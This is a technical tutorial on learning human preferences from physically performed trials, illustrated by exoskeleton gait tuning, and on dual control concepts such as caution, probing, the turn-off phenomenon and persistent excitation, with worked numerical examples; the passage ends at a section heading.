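# Learning preferences from behaviour that must be performed before it can be judged

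## Why some feedback requires a real trial

Preference learning estimates what a person wants from their choices between alternatives. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula but people can still tell which of two results they prefer. Often both results already exist as texts, pictures or recordings, and the person only has to compare them. But when the alternatives are ways of walking, driving or flying, a person or machine must perform them before anyone can judge them.

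Tuning a hip exoskeleton is a clear example. This motorised brace for the waist and thighs adds a push to each stride, and the best strength and timing of the push differ from wearer to wearer. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five healthy people to walk on a treadmill in such a device. Six numbers described the push over one stride. The wearer walked with one setting, then another, and chose between them, and an algorithm used the answer to pick the next pair. After 20 choices, wearers preferred the algorithm's final setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) had earlier applied the idea to walking without crutches in a full lower-body exoskeleton.

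An instrument could not easily have replaced the wearer's judgement in tuning a hip exoskeleton. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let eleven people adjust four of the device's timings with a thumbstick while they walked. The timings they chose differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride. But shifting a wearer's preferred timings by up to 8% of a stride did not significantly change the energy used in walking. Energy measurements would therefore have been almost the same across a wide range of settings, and they would not have captured comfort.

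A *trial* is one real execution of a behaviour, done at least partly to judge it. The *judge* is the person who gives feedback on trials, and a *comparison* is the judge's statement of which of two behaviours was better. Comparing two new gaits therefore takes two trials.

### Three costs of a trial

Most obviously, real trials take time, staff and equipment, and they tire the judge. Liu and colleagues needed an average of 20.6 minutes for the 20 comparisons and a short final check at a single walking speed. Because tiredness can distort choices, they gave wearers a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day's testing under two hours. Participants in the study by Schäfer and colleagues tried a median of 30.5 settings, with about 19 seconds and 39 steps for each.

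The cost of robot trials is mostly labour. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that ranks robot control programs by running two of them on the same task, in the same place, and recording which did better. For its first round, the team collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites in six weeks, or about 136 a day, and hired up to 30 full-time operators to run the robots, reset the scenes and assess the results. Much of that cost depends on which trials are chosen. When an algorithm selected the pairs, 400 to 500 comparisons were enough for the ranking to reach about 90% agreement with the full one, while uniform sampling needed roughly 1,000.

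The robots in that benchmark had no other work to do, so a clumsy run wasted little beyond the operator's time. Once a device is in service, the person who tests it is also the person it is supposed to help, so testing has a second drawback, which is that this person gets worse performance during the trial. A passenger has to sit through an automated car's braking to say whether it is too abrupt. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) studies the tuning of a car's driving style and assumes that each query takes a physical experiment with the human in it. If all the tuning happens in one session before years of use, the loss is small. If the device keeps adjusting itself in daily use, there is no separate test phase, and the device may serve the user less well whenever it tries something in order to learn.

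The third drawback is possible harm. The risk is small for healthy adults walking on a treadmill in a device with a weak motor, but greater for patients. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomised trial, recorded two device-related fractures. Both happened during the first standing and stepping, without a fall. X-rays suggested that the heel bones might already have had undiagnosed fractures, and no further device-related fractures occurred after the investigators added foot X-rays to the screening. It is hard to say how common such events are, because only 36 of the 87 studies in the *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* gave any information on adverse effects. One of these studies reported falls in three patients and attributed one of the falls to a programming error.

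The timing of these events matters more for tuning than their number. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, a newer review of 38 studies, found mostly mild problems such as skin redness, fatigue and local pain. They were most common when patients first wore a device or after training became more intense. An exploratory trial tends to create the same conditions by using an unfamiliar setting or a stronger push. None of this evidence comes from studies of tuning by preference, so it gives no rate of harm per trial, but it suggests that early trials and those with unfamiliar or stronger settings need the most care.

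Stored video clips avoid nearly all the burdens of a real trial. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of such feedback was enough for most of the tasks. A bad clip wastes a few seconds of the judge's attention, but nobody has to undergo the behaviour it shows, and a second judge can watch the same clip later. Experimenters can choose clips solely for how informative the comparison will be, but when they choose trials, they must also consider the effect on the person in the machine. A *hypothetical query*, which asks about a behaviour that nobody has executed, avoids the same burdens, provided that the judge can foresee what the behaviour would be like.

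### The formal problem

Let $x$ stand for a behaviour, for instance the six numbers that describe the exoskeleton's push, and let $u(x)$ be its utility, a number for how good the behaviour is in the judge's eyes. Nobody can observe $u$, and the judge could not write it down either. In round $t$ the agent, meaning whatever chooses the behaviours, executes two of them, $x_t$ and $x_t'$, and the judge says which was better. The standard link between utilities and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, use in this form:

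$$P(x_t \text{ preferred to } x_t') = \sigma\big(u(x_t) - u(x_t')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two equally good behaviours each win half the time. A lead of 1 in utility gives the better one a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The model therefore allows for a judge who makes mistakes, mostly when the utilities are close. Some versions, such as the one in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), multiply the difference by a constant $\beta$, which is larger for a more reliable judge. The formula uses only differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility would not change any of these probabilities, and comparisons can never reveal a behaviour's absolute utility.

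Liu et al. and Theiner et al. use the closely related probit model, which assumes that the judge feels each utility with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and picks whichever feels higher. The resulting curve has nearly the same shape. When a wearer could not tell two settings apart, Liu et al. recorded one vote for each, which leaves the estimated utilities unchanged but makes the estimate more certain.

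Both models assume that $u$ stays constant while the judge learns to use the device, which is doubtful for walking aids. Schäfer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people walked in an exoskeleton for about 109 minutes, over several days, before further practice no longer saved significant energy. A judgement made after 19 seconds may reflect the judge's first impression of a setting more than its lasting value.

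The agent's belief about $u$ is a probability distribution, called the *prior* before any trial and the *posterior* after it has been updated with an answer. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate $u$ by the probability of the answer under that $u$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If gait A is equally likely to be 2 units better or 2 units worse than gait B, one answer in favour of A raises the probability that A is better from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%.

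Real problems have infinitely many candidate functions $u$, which are usually handled with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the utilities of any finite list of behaviours follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the utilities of two behaviours are correlated, and the correlation is usually high for similar behaviours. A trial of one gait therefore also gives information about similar gaits, and the model provides an estimate and a margin of error even for gaits that nobody has tried. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) surveys 110 studies on real hardware and reports that most work on controller tuning uses this model. Comparisons leave the overall level of utility undetermined. The kernel that Liu and colleagues chose settles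 it by fixing the utility of the starting setting at zero, so every other utility is a gain or loss relative to the start.

Performance lost while testing enters as *regret*, the shortfall against always choosing the best behaviour $x^*$, added up over all rounds. Since each round has two trials, there is a choice of what to count. Ben Yahmed and colleagues distinguish average regret, in which both behaviours count, from weak regret, in which only the better of the two does:

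$$r_t^{\text{avg}} = u(x^*) - \frac{u(x_t) + u(x_t')}{2}, \qquad r_t^{\text{weak}} = u(x^*) - \max\{u(x_t),\, u(x_t')\}.$$

Suppose the best gait has utility 3 and the wearer tries gaits with utilities 2.8 and 1. The weak regret is 0.2 and the average regret is 1.1. Weak regret suits a shopper who sees two offers and takes the better one. A wearer has to walk in both gaits, so average regret is the right measure here, and Liu and colleagues use it without dividing by two. A method learns well in this sense if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

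Regret does not measure the resources that trials use or the harm they may do. Resources are represented by a limit on the number of rounds, and harm by a *safety constraint*, a condition such as "the torque at the hip stays below this value" that a behaviour must meet whatever its utility. The agent may accept a dull or uncomfortable trial in order to learn from it, but it may not break a constraint, however much it would learn. Stenger and colleagues distinguish constrained optimisation, where it can be enough for the final answer to respect the limits, from safe optimisation, where every trial must respect them. This distinction is vital for trials on people. Liu and colleagues took the simplest approach and confined all settings to a region they had fixed by hand beforehand.

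### What is unknown

The same framework covers several problems that differ in what the agent has to learn. Sometimes only the judge's preferences are unknown. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The limits on the system are fixed in advance, and the controller learns what to aim for from comparisons between trajectories. In other problems, the agent must also infer the safety limits from cautious trials. The *dynamics*, meaning how the system responds to the agent's actions, can be a third unknown. When a patient takes their first steps in an exoskeleton, all three are unknown: what the patient will find comfortable, how the patient's body will react to the push, and how much it can bear.

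Theiner and colleagues define utility directly on the controller's settings, so one unknown function covers both how the car will move with a given setting and how the passenger will like it. The agent then needs no separate model of the car's unknown dynamics, but it has to learn from comparisons what ordinary sensors might have measured. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) notes that each comparison carries only a small amount of information.

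Control theorists have studied learning through action for more than sixty years under the name *dual control*, which means choosing actions both for their immediate result and for the information they provide. The term comes from Alexander Feldbaum's papers of 1960 and 1961. Its usual problem, however, is the reverse of the exoskeleton's. In *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015), the controller is given a quadratic cost to keep low but does not know how the system will respond. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) also places the uncertainty in the dynamics. One exception is *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which treats a cruising car whose dynamics are known but whose most efficient speed is not. Even there, the car measures its reward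 as a number and uses no human feedback.

A small model shows what is at stake in the difference. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, consider a system with one unknown number $\theta$. The controller applies an input $a$ and measures $\theta a$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. If its belief about $\theta$ has variance $P$ before the measurement, the variance afterwards is

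$$P' = \frac{P}{1 + P a^2}.$$

With $P = 1$, an input of 0 leaves the variance unchanged, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth. The controller can calculate these effects before it acts because the formula does not include the measured value. It also has the loss function from the start, so it can find the best input once it has an accurate estimate of $\theta$.

An agent learning from comparisons has neither a known loss function nor Gaussian measurements. It is trying to learn the loss function, and no sensor measures it. The judge's answer gives only the direction of a difference, and sometimes the wrong direction. After a few answers the belief about $u$ is no longer exactly Gaussian, so Liu and colleagues have to approximate it, and how far an answer narrows the belief depends on the utilities. Unlike in the formula above, the agent doesn't reliably learn more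 from a more forceful action. If one of two gaits is plainly dreadful, the judge's answer is predictable, so the wearer endures the bad gait while the agent learns very little. The basic structure of dual control still applies to preferences, because an action incurs a loss now and also determines what the next observation can reveal. Results that rely on Gaussian measurements or a known loss need a new argument before anyone applies them to a judge's comparisons.

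## Caution and probing in dual control

In the papers that introduced dual control, the Soviet control theorist Feldbaum treated the unknown properties of a system as part of its state, alongside quantities such as position and speed. The controller then plans both how its inputs will move the system and how they will change its uncertainty about those properties. It does this with dynamic programming, which works out the best last decision for every situation that might arise, then the best second-to-last decision, and so on back to the present.

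Few problems were small enough to solve in this way. In the 1970s Edison Tse, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and a colleague developed an approximation that computers of the time could run, and their papers set out much of the vocabulary. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, distinguished two kinds of controller. A *feedback* controller uses past measurements but plans as if no more were coming, so anything it learns is "accidental". A *closed-loop* controller also allows for future measurements, so it can plan its learning. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected cost of an input into three parts. The first is the cost if the current estimates were exactly true. The second, the caution term, covers uncertainty that the input cannot remove but can make more or less harmful. The third, the probing term, covers the uncertainty that will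 remain when later decisions are made, which the input can reduce.

Probing is useful only if the input affects the uncertainty, a property that control theorists call the *dual effect*. Heirung, Paulson and colleagues (2018), in *Model Predictive Control with Active Learning under Model Uncertainty*, contrast it with *neutral* systems, where the input changes the estimates but not their uncertainty. A linear system with known parameters and Gaussian noise is neutral. If its cost is also quadratic, certainty equivalence is optimal and probing would be wasteful. A single unknown coefficient on the input is enough to give the system a dual effect.

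### One unknown number

Klenske and Hennig explain the difficulty with about the simplest system that has a dual effect:

$$x' = ax + bu + \xi.$$

In this section, $x$ is the state of the system and $u$ is the input, as is usual in control theory, rather than a behaviour and its utility. The state $x$ is the distance from a target at zero, $x'$ is the distance one step later, and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise. The controller knows $a$ but not $b$, which determines how strongly and in which direction the system responds to the input. Its belief about $b$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

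The cost is the squared distance from the target after the step plus $U$ times the squared input, where $U$ is the price of control effort. A certainty-equivalent controller puts $\mu$ in place of $b$ and minimises the cost as if that were the truth. A cautious controller averages the cost over everything that $b$ might be. The two inputs differ by a single term:

$$u_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{U+\mu^2}, \qquad u_{\text{cautious}} = -\frac{a\mu x}{U+\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

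To see where the extra $\sigma^2$ comes from, leave out the noise and average the squared error over the belief:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(ax+bu)^2\big] = (ax+\mu u)^2 + \sigma^2u^2.$$

Certainty equivalence makes the first term small and ignores the second. The second term grows with the square of the input, because uncertainty about $b$ makes the effect of a larger input harder to predict. A cautious controller balances the two terms, so it uses a smaller input when $b$ is more uncertain.

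Suppose $a = 1$, $x = 1$, there is no penalty on effort, the noise variance is 1, and the belief about $b$ has mean 1 and variance 4. Certainty equivalence gives $u = -1$, which would put the system exactly on target if $b$ were 1. But the standard deviation of $b$ is 2. If $b$ is 3, the system overshoots to $-2$, and if $b$ is $-1$, the push moves it the wrong way, to 2. The expected squared error before noise is 4, compared with 1 for doing nothing.

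The cautious input is $u = -0.2$, which gives an expected error of 0.8. This is the best possible input for this one step, although it barely improves on doing nothing.

The comparison changes when it includes learning. After the step the controller measures $x'$, and the variance of $b$ is divided by $1+\sigma^2u^2$, as in the earlier model with one unknown number. Certainty equivalence incurs a large loss on this step but cuts the variance from 4 to 0.8, which gives the controller a rough estimate of how the system responds. Caution incurs only a small loss, but the variance falls just to 3.45, so the response remains almost as uncertain as before.

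### How caution can stop learning

Caution can make the lack of knowledge permanent. When the variance is large, the controller applies a weak input, the resulting measurement is mostly noise, and the variance stays large. Control theorists call this the *turn-off phenomenon*. If the variance in the example were 100 instead of 4, the cautious input would be about $-0.01$, and the variance afterwards would still be 99.

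The problem is worse if $b$ changes over time, because the uncertainty then grows between measurements. As long as $x$ and the estimate of $b$ are both close to 1, the cautious input lowers the variance by less than 1 per step. If $b$ drifts enough to add 1 to the variance at each step, the controller becomes less certain every time and applies weaker and weaker inputs. Ritschel (2026), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, therefore recommends cautious controllers for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, and considers them unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

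A disturbance can restart learning. The cautious input is proportional to $x$, so when noise carries the system far from its target, the controller pushes harder and the resulting measurement is more informative. But if the estimate of $b$ is exactly zero, it gives no indication of which way to push. Both formulas then give $u = 0$ however large $x$ is, so the belief about $b$ never changes.

*A Continuous Time Formulation of Stochastic Dual Control* (Péron, Baker and colleagues, 2020) models a controller that does not know whether the state moves with its input or against it. At the start, the two are equally likely. On average, the controller's confidence in the true answer grows at a rate proportional to the square of the input, so an input a tenth as strong takes a hundred times as long to produce the same confidence.

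Turn-off also matters in industry. Heirung, Ydstie and Foss (2015), in *Dual MPC for FIR Systems*, cite one of the first uses of approximate dual control in the process industries, a 1995 controller for the motor load of a chip refiner. The controller improved performance by better detecting changes in the refiner's response and by preventing turn-off.

### Why probing needs a second step

A controller with one step left cannot benefit from new information, because it has no later decisions to make. The cautious input, which includes no probing, is therefore optimal for the last step of any problem. Probing can be part of the optimal input only when at least two steps remain.

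With two steps left, the controller chooses a first input $u_0$, measures the new state $x_1$, updates its belief about $b$ to a mean $\mu_1$ and a variance $\sigma_1^2$, and then applies the cautious input. For $a = 1$ and no price on effort, that last input leaves an expected squared error of $x_1^2\,\sigma_1^2/(\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2)$ before noise. The total to minimise is therefore

$$J(u_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[x_1^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\left[x_1^2\,\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\mu_1^2+\sigma_1^2}\right].$$

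Learning lowers the second term, because the fraction shrinks as $\sigma_1^2$ falls. Calculating the averages numerically for the example gives the following costs. Each error excludes the noise from its own step, which no input can affect.

| First input | Error at step one | Variance of $b$ afterwards | Error at step two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ (do nothing) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
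| $-0.2$ (cautious) | 0.80 | 3.45 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| $-0.33$ (about the best) | 0.89 | 2.77 | 1.39 | 2.28 |
| $-1$ (certainty-equivalent) | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 4.97 |

The best first input, $-0.33$, is about two thirds stronger than the cautious one, $-0.2$, and the difference is due to probing. The stronger input makes the first step worse by 0.09 and the second better by 0.19. It is still far weaker than the certainty-equivalent input, so a dual controller is also cautious, but less so than a controller that ignores the future. In the case that Klenske and Hennig plot, the lowest expected costs lie on either side of zero input, so doing nothing is not optimal.

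The total saving over plain caution is only about 4%, because just one later step benefits from what the first step reveals. If more steps followed, the same knowledge would be more useful.

### Why the exact solution is out of reach

The averages in the table had to be calculated numerically, even for two steps and one unknown, because the new mean $\mu_1$ depends on the measurement and appears in the denominator of a fraction whose average has no closed form. With a third step, the controller would have to minimise an average that contains another minimised average, and every further step adds another nested minimisation.

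Dynamic programming avoids the formulas by storing the best input for every possible belief about the state and the unknown parameters. Control theorists call this belief the *hyperstate*. In the example, it consists of the state and the mean and variance of $b$. A grid with 100 values of each has a million points, which a computer can handle. But a system with three noisily measured state variables and six unknown parameters needs 54 numbers even if the belief is Gaussian (nine means and 45 variances and covariances). A grid with ten values of each would have $10^{54}$ points.

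Åström and Helmersson were among the first to solve a dual control problem numerically. Their system had one state variable and one unknown parameter, and according to Heirung, Ydstie and Foss, planning 30 steps took them 180 hours of computing in the 1980s. Faster computers are of limited help because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, describes the optimal solution as easy to characterise but demanding to compute, and surveys the many approximations that engineers have devised instead.

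### Expanding the future cost

The approximation from the 1970s keeps the structure of the exact problem but simplifies the future. For each candidate input, the controller calculates a nominal path, which the system would follow if the current estimates were true and there were no noise. It approximates the loss from straying from this path with a quadratic function, using the first terms of a series expansion. It also estimates how much uncertainty would remain at each later step, before taking any of the measurements. The candidate's score is the total predicted loss. The controller uses a numerical search to find the input with the best score, applies it, and repeats the calculation at the next step.

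Tse tested the method on a simulated system with three state variables and six unknown parameters. In the first task, the controller had to bring one variable to a set value by the end of the run. Over twenty runs, the average cost was 114 for certainty equivalence, 14 for the dual controller and 6 for a controller that knew the parameters. In the second task, it had to bring all three variables to set values, and the costs were 104, 28 and 15 respectively. Certainty equivalence did better on this harder task because the more demanding target made it apply stronger control earlier, and so it learned more by accident. The dual controller applied stronger control from the start in the second task because that task required better knowledge. The dual controller took 45 seconds of computing per run, compared with 6 for certainty equivalence.

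The method did much worse in a later comparison by Bar-Shalom and Tse, who tested it on seven versions of a two-step problem, with 10,000 simulated runs for each input they compared. In six versions, a cautious controller that ignored future learning had a lower cost than the approximate dual controller, and in five of those the cautious controller's cost was within half a per cent of the optimum. They attributed this to the short horizon and to accidental learning.

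In the seventh version, the prior mean of $b$ was zero. Certainty equivalence and caution both did nothing in the first step and ended with a cost of 24.10. The approximate dual controller probed and reduced the cost to 18.70, close to the optimum of 17.60.

The series expansion loses accuracy away from the nominal path. The approximate controller probes where probing is essential, but it can probe too much or too little, and over a short horizon that error may do more harm than not planning to learn at all.

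### Adding a disturbance on purpose

A simpler way to prevent turn-off is to make the input larger or more varied than the cautious formula gives. One version that Ritschel describes sets a minimum size for the input. If the cautious input is smaller, the controller keeps its sign and raises its size to that minimum. With a minimum of 0.5 in the example, the input becomes $-0.5$, the expected error rises from 0.8 to 1.25, and the variance falls to 2. Another version adds a random signal that switches between two values, either all the time or only at certain moments.

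Such rules need almost no computing, and a lasting signal can provide persistent excitation, which keeps every parameter identifiable. But the designer fixes the size of the disturbance without calculating what the information is worth. In the example, an input of $-0.5$ is stronger than the best two-step input. If the signal does not shrink over time, it also keeps disturbing the system long after the estimates are good.

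Rantzer makes the randomness depend on the data. The controller picks a likely value of $b$ and checks how much better it fits the data than $-b$. If the difference is large enough, the controller applies the certainty-equivalent input. Otherwise it draws the input at random, with the same mean square as the certainty-equivalent input. When both values fit the data equally well, the average input is zero, and the controller can apply the certainty-equivalent input at full size with its sign chosen by a coin toss, whereas a cautious controller would apply no input.

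Rantzer proves that the expected total cost stays below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance for every $b$ in a given set. This guarantee covers the worst case, so the controller's average cost under any particular belief about $b$ may be far above the lowest possible. The proof assumes a single input and dynamics that are known except for $b$.

### Paying the controller for information

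The designer can change the loss function instead of disturbing the input. The controller still looks one step ahead, as a cautious controller does, but the loss function includes an extra term that rewards reducing uncertainty. In an encyclopedia article on dual control, Wittenmark points out that this term must depend on the input about to be chosen, since otherwise it could not affect the choice.

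Ritschel gives a formula in which one number, $\rho$, sets the size of the bonus. For the example it reduces to

$$u = -\frac{\mu x}{\mu^2-\rho\sigma^2}.$$

With $\rho = -1$ this is the cautious input, and with $\rho = 0$ it is the certainty-equivalent one. Positive values make the controller apply a still stronger input in order to learn. The best two-step input in the example, about $-0.33$, corresponds to $\rho = -0.5$. The formula doesn't determine that value, which depends on how many steps remain and what they will require. A poor choice of $\rho$ can lead to large errors. A $\rho$ of 0.1 gives an input of $-1.67$ and an expected error of about 11.6, and at 0.25 the denominator is zero.

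A second weakness is that a bonus for certainty rewards knowledge whether or not the controller will need it. Klenske and Hennig showed this in simulations, with 50 runs per controller, that compared certainty equivalence, certainty equivalence with an information bonus, and an updated version of the series expansion (the dual controller). In one task, a cart on a rail with an uneven slope had to stay still, then could be anywhere for a few steps, and then had to move precisely. The controller with the bonus explored from the beginning, when movement was penalised, while the dual controller waited until the cart's position didn't matter. Average costs were 2.49 for certainty equivalence, 2.64 with the bonus and 1.96 for the dual controller, compared with 1.75 for a controller that knew the parameters.

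In another task, the controllers modelled the parameters as drifting, so old estimates became less reliable. Once the cart no longer needed to enter one region, the dual controller let its estimates for that region go out of date, while the controller with the bonus kept going back to refresh them. The bonus controller's average cost was 84.91, against 1.62 for the dual controller and 1.76 for plain certainty equivalence. These were very simple systems, and a better-tuned bonus might have done less damage, but the bonus did worse than no exploration in all four experiments.

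### Planning the learning along with the control

*Model predictive control* plans several inputs ahead, applies the first, and then makes a new plan from the latest measurement. In its usual form it is certainty-equivalent. A dual version includes the future uncertainty in the plan. Heirung, Ydstie and Foss did this for systems whose output depends on recent inputs but not on earlier outputs. For such systems, they write the expected squared error at a later step $k$ as

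$$\big(\hat y_{k+1}-y^*_{k+1}\big)^2 + \varphi_k^\top P_k\,\varphi_k + r,$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted output, $y^*$ the target, $\varphi_k$ the list of recent inputs, $P_k$ the covariance matrix of the unknown parameters at that time, and $r$ the noise variance. The middle term plays the part of $\sigma^2u^2$ in the one-parameter example. The present covariance makes the controller cautious. Future covariances make it probe, because an input now can shrink them and so make later inputs less risky. The designer has no bonus to tune, and the probing fades by itself as the covariance approaches zero.

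In a small simulation with two unknown parameters, the controller planned four steps ahead. It began with a small input, then probed, and brought the output to its target after four steps. Each plan took 0.43 seconds on average.

This method does not guarantee the best plan, because the planning problem can have several local optima and the solver in the simulation searched only for a local one. The controller had also not yet been proved to keep the system stable. The plan lets the variances shrink but holds each parameter estimate at its current value, so it ignores the possibility that a measurement will change the estimate. If all the estimates are zero and the system is at rest, the optimal plan is to apply no input, as under cautious control.

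A branching plan can avoid that problem. *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty* (Arcari, Hewing and colleagues, 2020) divides the planning period into two parts. In the first, the plan branches into scenarios, each with its own updated knowledge, so the controller can plan to push left if it learns one thing and right if it learns another. In the second, each scenario keeps that knowledge fixed and has a single sequence of inputs. The plan does not account for learning after the first part, which has to be short because the number of scenarios multiplies with each step. With five outcomes per step, three steps make 125 scenarios.

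The extra planning in dual control is not always worthwhile. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) compares a dual controller with an ordinary adaptive one on a simulated industrial process. Both came very close to the optimum, and the study concludes that dual control was not essential there. The dual controller did all its probing in the first two sampling intervals, so an engineer could have worked out the probing in advance. By contrast, Cohen, Knochenhauer and Merkel (2023), in *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty*, found a substantial gap between near-optimal control and certainty equivalence in a stylised robot-control problem. Heirung, Paulson and colleagues saw the greatest benefit in systems that change abruptly, for example after a fault. Together with the seven cases of Bar-Shalom and Tse, these results suggest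 that dual control is most valuable where ordinary operation yields little of the information needed for control.

### Retreating to a familiar behaviour

Learning from comparisons is such a case. Suppose that a wearer's familiar exoskeleton gait has utility 0 and a new gait has utility either 2 or $-2$. An agent that is unsure which can keep using the familiar gait. If it does so in both halves of a comparison, the two utilities are equal, so the wearer is equally likely to choose either half, whatever the new gait is worth. As with $u = 0$, the agent's belief about the new gait doesn't change.

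Caution can cause this retreat, though it arises differently than in the control problem. There, the squared error itself penalises uncertainty. Expected utility includes no such penalty, so a cautious preference learner needs an explicit one. It could, for example, rank gaits by their expected utility minus one standard deviation. If the new gait has a 60% chance of being the good one, its expected utility is 0.4, but its standard deviation is 1.96, so its score is $-1.56$. The agent stays with the familiar gait even though the new one has a higher expected utility.

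An agent without any penalty can get stuck too. If the new gait has only a 40% chance of being good, its expected utility is $-0.4$. An agent that always uses whatever looks best now will never try it, so it will never find out if the gait is good. A motor that drifts off target forces its controller to act, and the controller learns from the response, but a wearer who walks comfortably enough in the familiar gait doesn't force the agent to try another.

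Looking one walk further ahead changes the decision, as it did in the table. Suppose the agent has the wearer try both gaits once and adopts the new one only if the wearer prefers it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wearer comparing utilities 2 and 0 names the better gait 88% of the time. The trial lowers expected utility by 0.4 but raises it by 0.56 for each later walk, even if the agent learns nothing more. The net gain is 0.16 with one later walk and about 56 with a hundred. This assumes the bad gait would be only unpleasant. If it were unsafe, a safety limit could rule out the trial.

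## What a trial reveals

A trial of an unfamiliar gait is worthwhile only if the wearer's answer can change the agent's belief, and for some trials no answer can. Control engineers have a standard way to calculate how much an experiment adds to what is already known. This calculation is simplest for sensors, which return numbers, but a version of it also works for comparisons.

### Information in every direction

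Suppose that each trial of an exoskeleton gives one measurement, such as the energy used in walking, and that the measurement equals $\theta^\top\varphi$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The list $\varphi$ contains the *features* of the behaviour, meaning the numbers that describe it, and $\theta$ contains their unknown weights. After $N$ trials the *information matrix* is

$$M_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top.$$

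A direction here is a combination of the weights, such as their sum or difference. The smallest eigenvalue of $M_N$ measures the information about the combination that the data determine least well. If this eigenvalue is zero, the agent has learned nothing about that combination.

Suppose the agent varies two features, the strength and length of the push, both measured as deviations from a standard setting. For 100 trials, it alternates between a push that is one unit stronger and longer and one that is one unit weaker and shorter. Every trial adds the same 2×2 matrix of ones, so the eigenvalues after 100 trials are 200 and 0. The agent knows the sum of the two weights with a standard error of 0.1, but it cannot tell how much of the effect comes from each feature. If it instead makes the push one unit stronger but one unit shorter in half of the trials, both eigenvalues become 100, and it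 can estimate each weight with a standard error of 0.1.

*Persistent excitation* means that such variation continues in every direction. It requires a fixed number of trials $W$ and a positive number $\alpha$ such that any $W$ successive trials add at least $\alpha$ to the information in each direction. The smallest eigenvalue then grows at least in proportion to the number of trials.

In *data-driven control*, engineers design a controller directly from recorded data, and they use a version of this condition that depends only on the inputs. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, give the standard definition. It uses a Hankel matrix, in which each row is the input sequence shifted by one step. For a single input over three steps, the matrix with two rows is

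$$H_2 = \begin{bmatrix} u_0 & u_1\\ u_1 & u_2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here and in the discussion of feedback below, $u$ is again an input and $x$ a state. The sequence is persistently exciting of order 2 if neither row of the matrix is a multiple of the other. For order $k$, the matrix has $k$ rows for each input, and all the rows must be linearly independent. The constant sequence 1, 1, 1 fails at order 2 because both rows are (1, 1), while the pulse 0, 1, 0 passes because its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

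The difference matters even for the simple noiseless system $x' = ax + bu$. If the input is always 1 and the state starts at 2, the state stays at 2 both when $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ and when $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.5$, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two cases. With the pulse, we can calculate $a$ and $b$ from the recorded states for any starting point, as long as $b$ is not zero.

In 2005, Jan Willems and colleagues proved a general version, which control theorists call the fundamental lemma. It applies to linear systems whose inputs can steer the state anywhere. For a system with $n$ state variables, $q$ inputs and no noise, an input sequence that is persistently exciting of order $n+1$ produces data that determine the system exactly. Such a sequence needs at least $nq + n + q$ steps (van Waarde, 2021, *Beyond Persistent Excitation*).

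### How feedback can hide a parameter

A controller in normal operation doesn't choose its inputs freely. It calculates them from the state, and this can remove the variation that identification needs. Suppose the controller always applies $u = -0.5x$. The system then follows

$$x' = (a - 0.5b)\,x.$$

The state halves at each step both when $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ and when $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.5$. Noise may make the recorded states vary, but the input is always exactly minus half the state, so we can learn only the combination $a - 0.5b$ from the data. Determining the system would require $n + q$ independent rows of recorded states and inputs, but a fixed feedback rule leaves at most $n$.

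Changing the rule separates the two systems. Under $u = -x$, the first goes to zero in one step, while the second keeps a quarter of its state. Adding a signal that doesn't depend on the state would also separate them. A certainty-equivalent controller changes its rule whenever its estimates change, so it gets some of this variation by accident, but the changes fade as the estimates settle, possibly on the wrong values.

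A preference learner can create the same problem without any feedback. If the learner always lengthens the push when strengthening it, the wearer's answers cannot show which change the wearer liked.

### What one comparison adds

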